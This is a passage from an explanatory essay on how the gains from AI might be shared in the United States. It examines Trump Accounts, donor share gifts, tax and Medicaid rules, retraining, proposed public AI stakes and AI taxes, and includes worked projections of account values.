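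The Intel stake shows that such investments can do well. The government got it for $8.9 billion, and Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July, for a gain of about $35 billion. That is roughly $100 per American, but households don't receive a gain on shares the Treasury holds unless the government distributes it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised the same doubt about the government's stakes in general, which might be meant for national security, secure supply chains or household wealth.

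### Trump Accounts

Trump Accounts have been open to contributions since July 2026. In January of that year, Trump (2026) called them "a thrilling new milestone for America" in *Remarks on the Trump Accounts Children's Savings Program*. Every American citizen under 18 can have one, but the government contributes $1,000 only for children born from 2025 to 2028, according to Accounting Today's *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026). Families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track large American companies, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before the year they turn 18.

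Parents have to claim and activate the account, as Marsden (2026) explains in *Trump Accounts update*. Schemes that require an application tend to miss some of the poorest families, who have the most to gain.

Wealthy donors have added large sums to Trump Accounts on top of the government's $1,000 grants. Michael and Susan Dell gave $6.25 billion in 2025. *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* (Lake, 2026) reports that on 30 September, the day after the lunch, the Treasury changed the rules to let people donate shares as well as cash, provided the gift goes through a charity. Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, pledged two million of her shares, and Reuters reported another donor in *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026).

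Musk then promised a SpaceX share to every American under 18, a gift worth about $10.7 billion, or $148 a child. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that by the end of November the promise had become two shares for every active account. This is the closest Musk has come to supplying the step missing from his argument, because it gives people without capital a claim on a company that builds the machines. But the claim is very small, and a child whose parents never activate the account gets nothing.

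Brady is sceptical of the donors' motives. Donors can deduct the full market value of the shares without paying tax on the gain, so other taxpayers in effect bear part of the cost. Children must keep donated shares for five years even if the price collapses. Shotwell said she would favour families near her home in central Texas, where SpaceX has faced lawsuits and protests. The gifts still have value for the children, but they are a poor substitute for a policy because donors choose who benefits and can stop whenever they like.

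Suppose a girl is born in 2026 and her parents activate her account. If her investments grow by r a year, the government's $1,000 becomes

*$1,000 × (1 + r)¹⁸*

At 7%, roughly the return a long-term share investor might hope for, that is $3,380. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, it will buy what $2,170 buys today. The table assumes that SpaceX's shares grow at the same rate as the rest, though a single company is much riskier than an index fund.

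| What goes into the account | Value at 18 | In today's money |
|---|---|---|
| The government's $1,000 | $3,380 | $2,170 |
| The same plus two SpaceX shares ($296) | $4,380 | $2,810 |
| Both, plus $50 a month from her family | $24,800 | $15,900 |
| Both, plus $5,000 a year from her family | $174,400 | $111,800 |

A girl whose family can't save ends up with enough for a used car or a term at a community college. If she left the money invested and withdrew 4% a year, she would get about $112 annually in today's money. Even if an AI boom raised returns to 15% a year for 18 years, the government's $1,000 would grow to only $12,400.

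The girl whose family saves the maximum has about 40 times as much. The accounts could therefore widen the gap in wealth between rich and poor children, even though each poor child is better off. Revell reports that family and friends had contributed more than $1 billion by November. That money presumably came mainly from households that could afford to save.

The bigger problem is that the accounts do nothing for today's adults, and the oldest children who qualify for the $1,000 turn 18 in 2043. A clerk who loses her job to an AI system in 2027 cannot draw on her daughter's account to pay the rent. With about 3.6 million births a year, the grants cost the government around $3.6 billion annually, or roughly 0.01% of national output, while a universal high income of $100,000 would cost 86%.

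### Taxes, health insurance and retraining

The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025, which also created Trump Accounts, lets workers deduct tips and overtime pay. The deductions can help a waiter or a nurse, but someone without wages has no tips or overtime to deduct.

The law also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. They could already deduct wages immediately, so this puts machines and workers on equal terms for income tax. However, employers also pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages. That is $2,295 a year on a $30,000 salary, while a $30,000 robot incurs no such tax. The tax system still slightly favours replacing people. As workers lose their jobs, the payroll tax that funds much of their retirement and health benefits also raises less money. A government that expected the future Musk predicts would probably want to shift taxes from labour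 to capital.

Health insurance policy has moved away from covering people without jobs. The extra Affordable Care Act subsidies lapsed, and the 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to do at least 80 hours a month of work, study, training or volunteering, starting by January 2027. Someone who lost their job to automation could comply by studying or volunteering, and the law exempts some groups, such as parents of young children. Still, the rule makes little sense in an economy where work is optional, and it strengthens the reporter's objection to Musk about people without jobs.

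Retraining is the measure that best fits Musk's "evolution of roles". Trump ordered his officials in April 2025 to aim for more than a million new apprentices a year, and under the AI plan he published that July, the Labor Department is to help pay for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI. Retraining could help a lot if as many people have to change occupations as McKinsey expects. But it provides an income only if an employer then hires the worker, so it cannot support people once machines can do the new job too.

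### Whether growth and jobs are enough

Sacks argues most clearly that they are. He thinks the forecasts of mass unemployment were wrong and badly damaged public trust, and he blamed Amodei and Altman for hyping AI's risks without explaining its benefits. By June both men had begun to retreat from the forecasts. Ma points out that they were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to sound more cheerful whatever they believed.

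His side has decent historical support. Vance is right that industrialisation did not leave most people without work, and a growing economy can raise living standards without a new benefit. If Sacks is right, large cash payments would also take money from investment and discourage people from doing work that still needed doing.

Sanders argues that growth will mostly enrich the owners. He says AI companies trained their models on what millions of people had written, so the public should own part of the result. That is a good argument for some public share, but not for half, since the companies also contributed engineers, chips and a great deal of investors' money. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with public equity but couldn't support 50%.

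Others would tax the companies. Axios lists a levy on a percentage of their pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017. A tax on income is probably the best of these for someone who wants abundance, because only profitable companies pay it. Taxes on tokens and robots raise the price of the cheap services that Musk says will make everyone better off, although Gates saw slowing automation somewhat as an advantage. Any of these taxes would also avoid making the government a shareholder in companies it regulates.

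Anthropic has supported universal capital accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. If adults could draw on them, these accounts would help a displaced clerk more than Trump Accounts would. In October, Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a "Public Benefit Fund". At the $2 trillion valuation Brady mentions, the fund would be worth $100 billion, or about $290 per American. But the fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so Anthropic's leaders can decide what counts as a public benefit. Brady adds that even a fund this large might not make up for the jobs lost to AI.

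Sacks and Sanders disagree largely about what kind of economy is coming. Sacks has the better case for the next few years if employers keep hiring, although workers' share of income is already falling, which suggests that growth alone may not reach them. His case fails in the economy Musk predicts, where few people would have jobs. The administration relies mainly on jobs to share the gains, which is odd because it also celebrates the technology that Musk expects to make jobs optional.

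### Which measures would produce a universal high income

None of the measures the administration has enacted would share the gains from AI broadly. Trump Accounts are universal only among children who are citizens, and the government's contribution would be worth a few thousand dollars when the child turns 18. The tax cuts and retraining programmes depend on people having jobs. The 5% stake could pay a useful dividend if AI profits became enormous, but it was still a proposal in December 2026.

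Sanders's 50% stake, or a tax that raised the same amount, could produce a universal high income, but only if output had first grown more than fourfold and AI companies kept a very large part of that output as profit. His bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it, and Munis thought it unlikely to become law.
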